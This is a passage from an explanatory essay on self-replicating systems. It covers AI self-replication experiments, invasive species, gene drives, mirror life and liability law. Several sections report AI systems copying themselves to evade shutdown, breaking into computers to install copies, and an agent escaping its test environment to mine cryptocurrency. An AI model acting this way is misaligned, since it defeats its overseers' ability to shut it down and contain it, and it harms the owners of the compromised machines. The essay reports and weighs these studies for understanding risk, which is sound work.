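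Pan and colleagues also described a system that copied itself to avoid shutdown. They had added code that detected the shutdown signal and prompted the system to replicate before it stopped, so the result does not show an instinct for survival. In another test, they told a system to make a copy and to tell that copy to make one too, and it did. Their warning that AI systems might form a species and collude against people goes far beyond these results. The following March, the same group reported that 11 of the 32 systems it tested could copy themselves.

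In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a more demanding set of tests developed at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. A system that spreads on its own has to obtain money or computing power, get hold of its weights, install them on new computers and stay there. RepliBench divides this work into 86 tasks. Five leading models succeeded at many of them, but the team concluded that none of the models yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

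UK AISI found that the models were consistently good at tasks such as using the websites of companies that rent out computers, but struggled to install copies on those computers and keep access to them. One task tests whether an agent can deploy copies of itself across a network, and whether those copies can then do the same. That ability is close to the definition of a self-replicating machine, and testing for it is better than testing whether one copy starts up. The institute also warned that a model that passed every separate task might still fail to combine them.

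### Copies that had to break in

The early tests mostly left out a worm's main difficulty, which is breaking into other people's computers. In May 2026, Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, in which models had to find and use a weakness in another computer before installing a working copy of themselves there. The smaller of two Qwen models succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts and the larger in 6 to 19 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent.

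The setting was still permissive. According to the website Live in the Future, the researchers told the agents to replicate, and the software approved the agents' commands without human review. Each target computer had processors powerful enough to run the copy and a weakness that a competent administrator would have fixed. In the real world, a model would have to find such computers itself.

The 81 per cent figure is for Opus 4.6 copying a Qwen model's weights, not its own. The new copy had the same instructions and tools as the original but a weaker model, so it would presumably succeed about as often as Qwen did. Anthropic does not publish Opus's weights, so the population would lose ability after the first generation, much like machines below von Neumann's minimum complexity.

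A population can keep growing even at a low success rate if copies can fail and try again. Each copy needs to make, on average, more than one further copy before somebody stops it. That takes about 17 attempts at a success rate of 6 per cent, three at 33 per cent and two at 81 per cent. Whether a copy gets that many attempts depends on how many suitable computers it can reach and how quickly people notice it. These tests measured neither.

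The rate of improvement may matter more than any single score. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside commentator, Casanova-Mazet, who pointed out that the success rate for Anthropic's leading models rose from 6 to 81 per cent within 12 months. The models attempted the same series of steps each time, so this is good evidence that they became more skilled, but not that they can succeed against well-defended computers.

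Other researchers have built a complete program of this kind. In *Import AI 467*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a prototype virus from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions. It uses AI models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers to work out how to infect more. The researchers designed it to spread, as Morris did with his worm.

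### Household devices

On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, who work for Anthropic, suggested in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be only months away from copying themselves among cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. They argued that a population of these models might take days to double, but that nobody could stop it by turning off a single machine.

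The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) sets out their three main results. A model with nine billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. A 26-billion-weight model ran across 15 Android television boxes at 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second. In the third experiment, models tried to copy software through a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was the only freely downloadable model to complete the whole cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

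The researchers had built the network to test copying, and its machines accepted connections without a login. They acknowledged that this made the result an upper limit on what a model could do in the real world. GLM-5.2 was also too big for the imitation devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server. According to Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026), GLM-5.2 installed a small Meta model on each machine.

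| Date of report | Model that did the copying | Model it copied | Obstacles | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Qwen 2.5 (72 billion weights) | Itself | None | 9 of 10 trials |
| December 2024 | Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | Itself | None | 5 of 10 trials |
| May 2026 | Qwen 3.5 (122 billion) | Itself | Known weaknesses left open | 6–19% |
| May 2026 | Qwen 3.6 (27 billion) | Itself | Known weaknesses left open | 33% |
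| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | Known weaknesses left open | 81% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | Known weaknesses left open | 33% |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.2 | A small Meta model | No login required | All 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials |

If small models keep improving as they have in the past, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and a working replicator could follow soon after. They call the date a rough estimate. It assumes that a small model as capable as GLM-5.2 by a general measure will be able to do the whole job of self-replication. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, told Engadget that he would have expected serious cause for worry around the summer of 2027, about half a year later.

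In one experiment relevant to whether copies stay true to the original, each run of the nine-billion-weight model left notes for the next. Infobae reports that the success rate for getting a model working rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* gives the fifth generation's rate as 84 per cent and compares the process to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

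The weights stayed the same throughout, so a check for copying errors would have found nothing wrong, but the later runs were better at the task than the one an inspector would have tested before release. An engineer could forbid notes or have people read them, but only while the engineer still has access to the copies. Either would be easier than inspecting billions of weights. Unlike the notes, advice from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not improve the small model's results, because the small model could not come up with useful questions.

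### The dispute over the October report

The best-known criticism appeared in a Reuters story by Satter and Varghese, which was carried by other outlets, including Global News as *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Reuters that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". He found the paper interesting but thought it contained more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Infobae points out that Anthropic sells models whose weights it keeps private, so it benefits if people see freely downloadable weights as the danger. Anthropic's interest in the conclusion is a reason to check the experiments carefully, but it does not make them wrong.

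Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, went further. According to The Dispute Index, he said the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had set them up to succeed. He is right that no model in the network experiment copied itself, and using a connection that needs no login hardly counts as hacking. But Zhou and Freeman presented the experiment as a simplified test of whether a model could carry out the whole sequence, and most of the models they tried failed.

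Bailey's criticism is more useful because it concerns how such a botnet would work. He expects self-replicating models to appear, but called the term "somewhat of a misnomer" for what Anthropic had tested. A worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine, whereas in Anthropic's design a model too large for one device runs in pieces on many. Bailey thinks a real botnet of this kind would install only a small program that took its instructions from elsewhere in the network.

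If he is right, that weakens the claim that there would be nothing central to switch off. In the network experiment, anyone could have stopped the copying by turning off the server that ran GLM-5.2. Each television box held two layers of the model, which needs every layer to work, so without spares, one household could stop the whole model by unplugging its box. If each box were on and connected 95 per cent of the time, all 15 would be available at the same time less than half the time. A designer could add spares, but each copy would then need more boxes.

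Other experts were more worried. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver told Reuters that an AI worm able to improvise ways to take over devices was a concern, even though it was tested in controlled conditions. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University treated the report as a hypothetical. She thought the possibility was worth considering after three months of revelations about AI systems acting outside human control, but said nobody yet knew how likely it was.

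Martin and Li are partly answering different questions. The experiments make it more plausible that software will soon be able to spread to new kinds of device without a programmer's help, but they don't show that there is an emergency now.

### Whether ordinary defences would be fast enough

Bailey expects AI to change the costs of attack and defence more than the methods, and recommends familiar precautions such as repairing known weaknesses, isolating devices and using good passwords. Zhou and Freeman also suggest that internet providers quarantine customers whose devices are infected. Infobae reports that this removed 92 per cent of Mirai infections within 14 days.

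The same rate of removal might be enough against the kind of worm they describe, depending on how fast it copies itself. Setting up each new copy on the television boxes would take between 71 and 150 hours. At the faster speed, an unchecked population would grow about 27-fold in 14 days, so removing 92 per cent would leave roughly twice as many copies as at the start. At the slower speed, the same removal would leave about 40 per cent as many as at the start. The calculation is rough, since quarantined devices would also stop infecting others, but it suggests that providers would need to act quickly and might still succeed.

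They would probably have some time, whereas Morris had only a few hours. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices. If each copy of the model needed 15 devices, spreading to that many would take about 17 doublings, or seven to fifteen weeks. A slow worm could still go unnoticed for much of that time, because few people check what their television box is doing.

Safeguards built into the model are less promising. Canal told Engadget that nobody has a robust way to stop a freely downloadable model from acting as a worm, because users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. The makers of such a model, like those who published the plans for the RepRap printer, no longer control who uses it or for what.

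### Software does not build computers

A worm copies only information. In the engineers' terms, it has no closure in materials or energy, because each copy needs a computer that people built and electricity that people supply. Once every suitable computer has a copy, the worm cannot make more computers, whereas the machines on the beach make their own bodies from sand and seawater. Software replicators arrived decades before physical ones because they don't have to build their own hardware. For the same reason, worms can teach us more about how people lose control than about how fast machines could damage the environment.

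Ecological harm from self-copying software is mostly indirect. According to Infobae, two million infected television boxes would have at most the computing power of about 40 advanced AI chips. If each box drew five watts, they would use 10 megawatts in total, about one two-millionth of the power people now use. Software could do much more harm by interfering with equipment. Digital Trends mentions hackers who heated hundreds of refrigerators in French supermarkets and spoiled the food. A worm that similarly disrupted sewage works could poison rivers, but it would do so through machinery that people had already built and connected.

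People can also stop software physically, by unplugging a computer or disconnecting it from the network. In 1988 some sites disconnected themselves to keep the Morris worm out, which also cut them off from people who had worked out how to remove it. Today, disconnecting a hospital or a power company might do more damage than the infection. To stop the copies, people would also have to know which computers to unplug.

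People started the copying in every case described here. Morris and the makers of Mirai released their programs deliberately, and researchers designed the AI tests to see whether systems could copy themselves. The tests therefore measure ability and provide little evidence of whether a model would copy itself unasked. Researchers in China reported that an experimental AI agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science. Mining cryptocurrency is a way of acquiring resources, which is one of the abilities RepliBench tests, but the agent is not reported to have copied itself.

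If a model began copying itself without being told to, people would still have trained it, connected it to other computers and given it permission to run commands. But the copying would be harder to trace to anyone's choice than it was with Morris, who wrote the rule about every seventh answer himself. The people who trained the model might never have considered copying, and the person who gave it access might have asked only for help with another task.

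## What released organisms show

Living things are the only replicators known to have damaged whole ecosystems after people released them. They do this in much the same way as the machines on the beach would, by turning their surroundings into more of themselves. A toad, for example, builds its body from whatever it can catch, whereas a computer worm needs people to build the computers it runs on.

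People have moved species around the world for centuries, and the results are well studied. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) reviewed the evidence in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, written for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on nature. They counted more than 37,000 species that have become established in new regions after people brought them there. Studies have found harm from about 3,500 of them. These invasive species contributed to 60 per cent of recorded animal and plant extinctions and were the only known cause of 16 per cent. Most of the extinctions happened on islands. The estimated cost of invasive species in 2019 was more than $423 billion, of which only 8 per cent was spending on managing them and the rest was damage.

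Most introduced species do no recorded harm, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones will. A comb jelly called the sea walnut ate so much plankton in the Black Sea that it contributed to the collapse of the anchovy population. It also reached the Mediterranean, the Baltic and the North Sea, where no such collapse followed. A regulator who had tested it in any of those three seas would have learned little about its effects in the Black Sea. Similarly, a licensing authority that tests a self-replicating machine on one beach learns little about what it would do on another.

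### Toads for the cane fields

In the 1930s beetles were damaging sugar cane in Queensland, and the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations hoped that cane toads would eat them. According to the news site The Conversation, an Argentinian moth introduced in 1926 had already brought an invasive cactus under control, which persuaded many people that the way to control a pest was to release a natural enemy.

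In June 1935 the entomologist Reginald Mungomery caught 102 toads in Hawaii. All but one survived the voyage, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*. The survivors bred in an enclosure, and on 19 August the Bureau released 2,400 toads around Gordonvale. The National Museum of Australia notes that nobody had studied what the toads might do to the environment or even established that they would eat the beetles.

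Beetles were only a small part of the toads' diet. Environment & Society Portal's *Invasion of the Cane Toad in Australia* puts their number in 1980 at well over five million, spread through almost all of north-eastern Australia, where they harmed native wildlife. Going from 2,400 to five million takes 11 doublings, or about one every four years. In the enclosure, the toads had doubled about every 13 days. Even if there were 50 million by 1980, they would have doubled only once every three years on average. Breeding in captivity was a very poor guide to growth in the wild, but the slower growth was still enough for the toads to spread across a region.

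Walter Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, warned publicly that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit. Eminent scientists dismissed his fears as "radical and biologically impossible apprehensions". The Bureau could therefore say that most experts supported it, but it had been warned. It also kept toads in an enclosure for two months and could have tested whether they would eat the beetles before releasing them, since it had no way to recall them afterwards.

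### A virus that escaped from an island

According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Thomas Austin introduced the country's rabbits in 1859 for hunting. In the 1950s the agency released the virus that causes myxomatosis, which killed millions of rabbits until the survivors became resistant. By 1995 Australia had an estimated 300 million rabbits.

CSIRO was much more careful with its next virus, rabbit calicivirus. In March 1995 it began a trial in quarantine on Wardang Island, off South Australia, and did not plan to release the virus until 1998. The researchers kept rabbits in pens inside a fenced square kilometre, checked the fences every day and tested the blood of wild rabbits outside the pens. They knew insects might carry the virus, so they set traps and sprayed.

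Rabbit calicivirus escaped from Wardang Island after six months, probably on insects. Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996) links the escape to an experiment that began on 13 September. Five days later, warm weather brought out more insects, and a light westerly wind matched the direction of the virus's spread. The virus had reached Queensland by December. Story, Berman and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations*, found that it then crossed the state at 91 kilometres a month or more. It killed up to 98 per cent of the rabbits in arid areas, according to PestSmart's *Key facts about rabbit biocontrol in Australia*, but from the 2000s rabbits began to develop resistance to this virus too.

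The escape did roughly what CSIRO had hoped to do three years later, which made it easier to forgive, but it also cut the safety review short. *Germans rejected CSIRO call for rabbit virus* (da Silva, 1995) reported a claim that German scientists had refused to send samples because they were worried about Australian wildlife, and described pressure on CSIRO to publish its safety studies. If the virus had infected native animals, nobody could have removed it from the wild, and some people would not have wanted to. *War on rabbits goes awry Down Under* (1996), in the campaigning newspaper Animal People, reported that farmers were paying $75 each for infected rabbits to release on their land.

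Officials admitted in November that the virus had escaped by accident. It is much less clear whether anyone was held responsible for the virus or the toads than how they spread. In both cases public bodies acted openly to help farmers, and there was no obvious villain. But the cases differ considerably on the view that people are responsible for how they design the process. The Bureau released its toads almost untested, while CSIRO started small, monitored its trial and tried to block the route by which the virus probably escaped.

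CSIRO's experience suggests that testing self-replicating machines at a closed site is risky, because the test is itself a small release contained only by the fence. A safer test would use machines that also need an ingredient they cannot find outside the site, so that a single failure would not let them spread.

### Genes that spread themselves

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that spreads through a wild population because offspring inherit it more often than an ordinary gene. Animals normally carry two versions of each gene and pass on one, so each version has an even chance of reaching any offspring. A drive built with the gene-editing tool CRISPR makes an enzyme that cuts the matching stretch of DNA on the partner chromosome. The cell often repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so all the offspring inherit it. Sometimes the cell instead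 joins the cut ends, leaving a small mutation that makes that version of the gene resistant because the enzyme can no longer cut it.

Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, asked whether such resistance would stop a drive from spreading. Let *P* be the share of cuts that the cell repairs by copying the drive, and *f* the number of offspring a carrier has compared with a normal animal. A carrier with one copy passes the drive to a fraction (1 + *P*)/2 of its offspring instead of a half, so a rare drive tends to spread if

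*f × (1 + P) > 1*

If the drive reduces its carriers' offspring by a tenth, *f* is 0.9 and *P* has to be only a little over 11 per cent. *P* was typically between 37 and 99 per cent in the drives that laboratories had reported.

The formula leaves out chance, which matters when there are only a few carriers, so the team also ran simulations. With *P* at 50 per cent and the same reduction in carriers' fitness, the drive almost always invaded after ten animals were released. Resistance usually kept it from taking over completely, but more than half the population had to be resistant beforehand to hold the drive's average peak below 10 per cent. The team then simulated five separate groups of 100 animals. One migrant every two generations was enough to make the drive almost certain to reach a second group. Chance has a greater effect in mosquitoes, which lay many eggs, so releasing about 70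 of them would be equivalent to releasing ten of the simulated animals.

These results come from a model that leaves out local ecology. They apply to drives that alter a population, but a drive designed to shrink a population might die out with its hosts before it reached another. Noble and colleagues also thought that most laboratory drives would do little ecological harm, and they worried more about a public backlash. But the US National Academies had tentatively endorsed contained field trials, and based on the model, such trials might not stay contained. Noble's team concluded that self-propagating drives suit projects such as malaria prevention, which aim to reach every wild population of a species.

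New Zealand has a programme to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) discusses reports that the country was considering gene drives. Possums are pests in New Zealand but native to Australia, which wants to keep them. A self-propagating drive that worked in New Zealand could therefore destroy Australia's possums if it crossed the sea.

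Other designs are self-limiting. In a split drive, the gene for the cutting enzyme is separate from the part that gets copied, so it becomes rarer and the spread fades. A daisy-chain drive is a series of elements, each of which needs the one before it to spread. Nothing drives the first, so the series eventually runs out, much like Ellery's tail of magnetic rings. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*, studied drives that spread only once they are common enough, so a few escaped animals would not start an invasion.

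Engineers could apply the last idea by making a machine that needs parts from several neighbours before it can copy itself. A stray machine would then be harmless. This design would not have saved the seagrass in the beach case, because 2,048 machines arrived together.

Geneticists have also proposed a second drive that would overwrite a harmful one. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out that this would leave the CRISPR machinery in the wild population. Like the rabbit viruses, the second drive would be released to correct the effects of an earlier release.

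### Mirror life and the decision not to build it

Kevin Esvelt and George Church, who worked on the gene-drive model, were also among 38 scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Many biological molecules can take either of two forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one, because it cannot reverse so many molecules at once, but scientists might be able to build one in a laboratory.

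Living things recognise molecules largely by their shape, so immune systems might hardly respond to a mirror bacterium, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could use fewer kinds of nutrients than its rivals, but the common bacterium *E. coli* grows well on nutrients that have no handedness, and a mirror version would too. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

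Adamala and colleagues considered making a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, as the Foresight Institute proposed for machines. They found this inadequate, because the bacterium might evolve to live without the nutrient and anyone who had the organism could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients or crops, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem. The benefits also looked small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. The group therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that the fears are mistaken.

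The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that some researchers thought it too early for alarms and moratoriums because nobody had established that mirror life was feasible or documented any threat from it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* concedes that many of the risks are extrapolations and that some could be confirmed only by making the organism. Scientists can still test parts of the argument safely, for example by studying how immune systems respond to mirror proteins.

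The case is unusual because some of the people calling for restraint had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala had been one of four leaders of a large US government-funded project on the cells, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. Before the replicator had hurt anybody, they accepted a forward-looking duty not to build it, although this did some harm to their own careers.

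Governments and international bodies have begun to follow. *Mirror Life*, a 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to define red lines, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a moratorium. In July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for a class of dangerous research, which includes the creation of mirror organisms, according to a footnote quoted in Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). Researchers who break the rules can become ineligible for funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). But The Straits Times notes that no binding global ban exists and that many of the restrictions do not cover privately funded work.

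There is probably still time before anyone can create mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to do so in the next ten to 30 years. But related work is advancing. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, assembled from non-living chemicals, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It is not a mirror cell, and The Straits Times does not count it as alive.

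A strategy from the research organisation RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. If so, the decision whether to create mirror life has to come before that experiment.

Would the same restraint hold for self-replicating machines? Mint lists five conditions that it thinks made the mirror-life pause possible:

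- the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm;
- no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part;
- the researchers were few enough to coordinate;
- no state had staked its position on getting there first;
- the pioneers were willing to give up their own work.

One case cannot show that all five conditions were necessary. Nobody was close to success, which also helped, because stopping meant giving up less than it would have later. Still, the firm on the beach fails the second condition outright, because it wanted to sell magnesium. An industry of self-copying factories would probably fail the fourth as well.

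### How far the comparison holds

Organisms have full closure, meaning they make every part of themselves. They also feed on matter that no supplier controls, and they evolve. Today's machines do none of these things, and people still supply their finished motors and chips. We therefore can't use the record of invasive species to judge the danger from existing robots. It would become relevant only if somebody built a machine that could live off its surroundings.

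Even then, some of this evidence would not carry over to machines. The toads' doubling times depend on toad biology. Nobody could have fitted the toads with an off-switch or a serial number, and a virus on a fly is much harder to find than a large machine. In other ways, surroundings can cope better with organisms than with machines. Rabbits evolved resistance to both viruses, but seagrass is unlikely to adapt in a few years to a machine that takes its light.

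A release of self-replicating machines would also be hard to reverse, because the machines would multiply and spread as organisms do. The difficulty depends heavily on the place. Roy and colleagues report that 88 per cent of eradication attempts on 998 islands succeeded, especially those against vertebrates, while most attempts in the sea failed. An island limits how far the survivors can go. The firm's machines had propellers and access to open water, so eradicating them would be more like the failed attempts at sea, though they would be easier to catch than larvae.

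Harm may also appear long after a release. Some species remain rare for years, then spread when a competitor disappears or something new begins to carry them. A machine population limited by a shortage of one metal might also spread if people started dumping scrap that contained it. A few years without harm would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and a firm whose first machines had caused no alarm might be poorly prepared when they began to spread.

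Borders offer limited protection. Roy and colleagues note that poor inspection in one country weakens the defences of others, and that a few people often gain from an introduction while many others suffer the losses. The neighbouring country in the beach case could have inspected every ship entering its ports and still lost its seagrass, because another government had issued the licence.

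## How the law assigns responsibility for things that multiply

The neighbouring country could ask a court to make somebody pay for the damage to its seagrass. Courts have little or no experience of self-replicating machines, but they have dealt for centuries with things that spread beyond their keeper's control. They have often decided who should pay without asking who controlled each step of the spread.

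### Rabbits, reservoirs and solvents

In Boulston's Case (1597), one of the oldest English decisions on the subject, a man made burrows on his land for rabbits, which multiplied and damaged his neighbour's land. The judges held that he was not liable, because the rabbits were wild animals that stopped being his once they left, and the neighbour was free to kill them. The firm on the beach could hardly use this argument, since a manufactured machine is not a wild animal, even after it swims away.

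*Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) set a much stricter rule for keepers. A mill owner had hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless and did not know about the shafts, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held him liable. According to Thomson's *The rule in Rylands v Fletcher*, people who put their land to a "non-natural" use, by keeping something there that is "likely to do mischief if it escapes", are strictly liable for the natural consequences of its escape. Strict liability means the victim does not have to prove fault.

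This rule suits the first machine on the beach fairly well. A farmer whose cattle trample a neighbour's corn is no less responsible because most of the herd were born on the farm. The same reasoning applies if the firm objects that it brought only one machine onto the shore and that the others were built there.

English judges have since narrowed the rule. Fordham (2004), in *Surviving Against the Odds*, explains that it never became as important as it first seemed likely to, because the law of negligence grew up beside it and judges disliked imposing liability without fault. In *Cambridge Water Company v. Eastern Counties Leather Plc* (1993), a tannery had spilled solvents before 1976, and some of them reached a borehole that supplied drinking water. The House of Lords decided that the victim must show that the defendant could have foreseen damage of that kind, and that the tannery could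 not have foreseen it. Lord Goff thought that Parliament was generally better placed than the courts to impose strict liability for high-risk operations. In *Transco Plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), the same court kept the rule but refused to apply it to a leaking pipe that supplied water to a block of flats. The property magazine Estates Gazette lists several defences, including legal authority for the activity, an act of God, and the act of an independent third party. It adds that very few claims in the previous century had succeeded on this rule alone.

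The foreseeability limit would not protect the firm from liability for the sand or the seagrass. Its machines ran on sand and sunlight, so anyone could have predicted that many of them would strip a beach and shade the shallows. The unknown compound that killed young shellfish is much more like the tannery's solvent, so the firm might escape liability for that harm. Its licence could also be a defence at home, but a licence for one machine there gives little authority for 2,048 across the border.

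The law also limits who can claim. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), an English court considered a familiar kind of replicator, a cattle virus that it assumed had escaped from a laboratory. Auctioneers sued for lost business after the authorities closed the local cattle markets. Their claim failed because the virus threatened other people's cattle but nothing the auctioneers owned. Fishers on the neighbour's coast could fail for the same reason if they lost their catch but not their boats.

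### Getting in, and doing damage

Robert Morris, whose worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, had not meant to harm anybody's computer. He was convicted under a federal statute that punished anyone who "intentionally" accessed certain computers without authorization and so caused losses of $1,000 or more. He appealed, arguing in part that the prosecution had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access.

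The appeals court rejected this argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991), mainly because Congress had changed the wording of the law. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version put "intentionally" before the access alone. The judges concluded that someone who meant to get in was responsible for the damage that followed, whether or not they wanted it.

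Morris also argued that he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and had at most exceeded the access they gave him. The court pointed out that the worm guessed passwords and used flaws in other programs to enter computers where he had no account. It quoted the trial judge's view that Morris might have merely exceeded his authority when he first inserted the worm, but had designed it to spread to computers he had no right to use. This part of the judgment matters most for replicators because the judges treated every entry as Morris's own, since he had designed the worm to spread, even though he did not choose the computers one by one and copies of copies entered most of them. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

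This reasoning requires a person who intended the copies to get into other people's computers. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, report some trials in which an AI system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people meant to shut it down and copied itself to another device without being told to. They designed the scenario to test for this behaviour, so the trials are weak evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere. But if a model broke into other people's computers in this way, prosecutors would struggle to show that any person intended the access. The case would have to be prosecuted as an offence based on recklessness or negligence, or brought as a claim for compensation instead.

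### Released organisms and damage to nature

The European Union's Environmental Liability Directive, *Directive 2004/35/EC* (2004), protects nature itself, whereas most of the law discussed so far protects people and their property. It applies the "polluter pays" principle to damage to protected species and habitats, to water, and to land where contamination threatens human health. For a list of risky activities, the operator has to pay even if it was not at fault. The list includes the use of genetically modified micro-organisms in closed facilities and the deliberate release of any genetically modified organism. For other activities, the operator pays only if it was at fault or negligent, and only for damage to protected species and habitats.

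The list was not written with self-replicating machines in mind, but a court might find that another entry covers the firm's machines, such as the one for industrial installations that need a pollution permit. If no entry covered them, the neighbouring country would have to show that its seagrass was a protected habitat and that the firm was at fault. Fault should not be hard to prove against a firm that released a copying process it had no means of stopping.

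The firm could not easily argue that it stopped being the operator when the machines swam away, because the definition of "operator" includes the holder of a permit for the activity. The definition of "emission" is less helpful to the neighbour, because it covers the release of substances, preparations, organisms and micro-organisms, and a machine made of gears and tanks is none of these.

Member states may also excuse an operator from paying for restoration if it was not at fault and either a public authority had expressly authorised the emission or event, or scientific knowledge at the time did not suggest that the activity was likely to cause environmental damage. The firm can use neither defence because it was careless. But a firm that had tested its machines for years in a closed lagoon could use the second defence wherever a government had adopted it, and the public would then pay to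 restore the coast.

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, adopted in 2010 and in force since 2018, sets similar rules for modified organisms that cross borders. Members must require the responsible operator to act if such an organism does significant damage to biodiversity, or is likely to without intervention. The operator might be the developer, exporter, permit holder or carrier. The protocol also covers accidental crossings, as countries need if a neighbour releases a replicator. But it binds only the states that join it. If a gene drive meant for New Zealand's possums reached Australia, the protocol would be of little use, because Australia has not joined even the agreement it supplements.

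Both sets of rules depend on what the replicator is made of. They cover any organism whose genes somebody has altered, however harmless, but not a metal machine that multiplies just as fast. They probably do not cover a xenobot built from frog cells with unaltered genes either. Legislators chose these definitions because they were worried about genetic engineering. They could cover both machines and organisms by adding a category for anything that people make and release that can copy itself in the open.

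### Products, software and things that learn

A different body of law deals with manufactured goods. From 9 December 2026, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, will replace rules from 1985. A manufacturer will have to compensate people injured by its defective products, even if it was not careless.

A machine is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so the firm could not rely on the fact that every machine had worked as designed. A victim would not have to examine each of the 4,096 machines. According to the recitals (the opening explanatory notes) of the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), in the version prepared for signature, a court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective.

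The new rules count software as a product, along with "digital manufacturing files", which are templates that let automated tools make a physical object. The stored plan in von Neumann's machine fits that description well. If engineers sold the firm a plan with a dangerous flaw, the engineers could be liable for the plan and the firm for the machines. But the directive excludes free and open-source software shared outside any business, and its recitals limit liability for manufacturing files to those supplied commercially. The inventors of the RepRap printer, who gave their plans away, would therefore probably not be liable under it.

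The directive also covers products that change after sale. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning, and under the recitals a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. This largely resolves the worry that nobody is responsible for what a machine learns, at least for compensation.

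The law is less clear about a copy changed by a copying error. Manufacturers can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product into service. The firm could argue this about a miscopied machine, but the victim seems to have the better argument, that a predictable error rate is a defect in the original design. A person or company that substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others legally becomes its manufacturer. A machine cannot become one, so when one machine alters the next, either the original manufacturer remains liable or nobody is.

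The directive could discourage manufacturers from keeping the means to update or recall their products. If a manufacturer can still send software updates to a product, the product remains within its "control", and the manufacturer cannot excuse a failure to send an update that safety required. A manufacturer that cuts all contact on the day of release avoids this continuing duty. Courts can correct this incentive by treating the lack of any means of recall as a defect in itself, which the directive allows because design is one of the factors they must consider.

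In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on showing fault. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, to link a company's fault to what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. This leaves a gap for self-copying software, because the product rules compensate only individuals, and not for data they use in their work. A business whose computers had been overrun by somebody else's model would have to rely on its own country's ordinary fault rules.

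### What the neighbour could recover

If both countries on the beach belonged to the European Union and a court found the machines defective, the two directives would divide the losses as follows.

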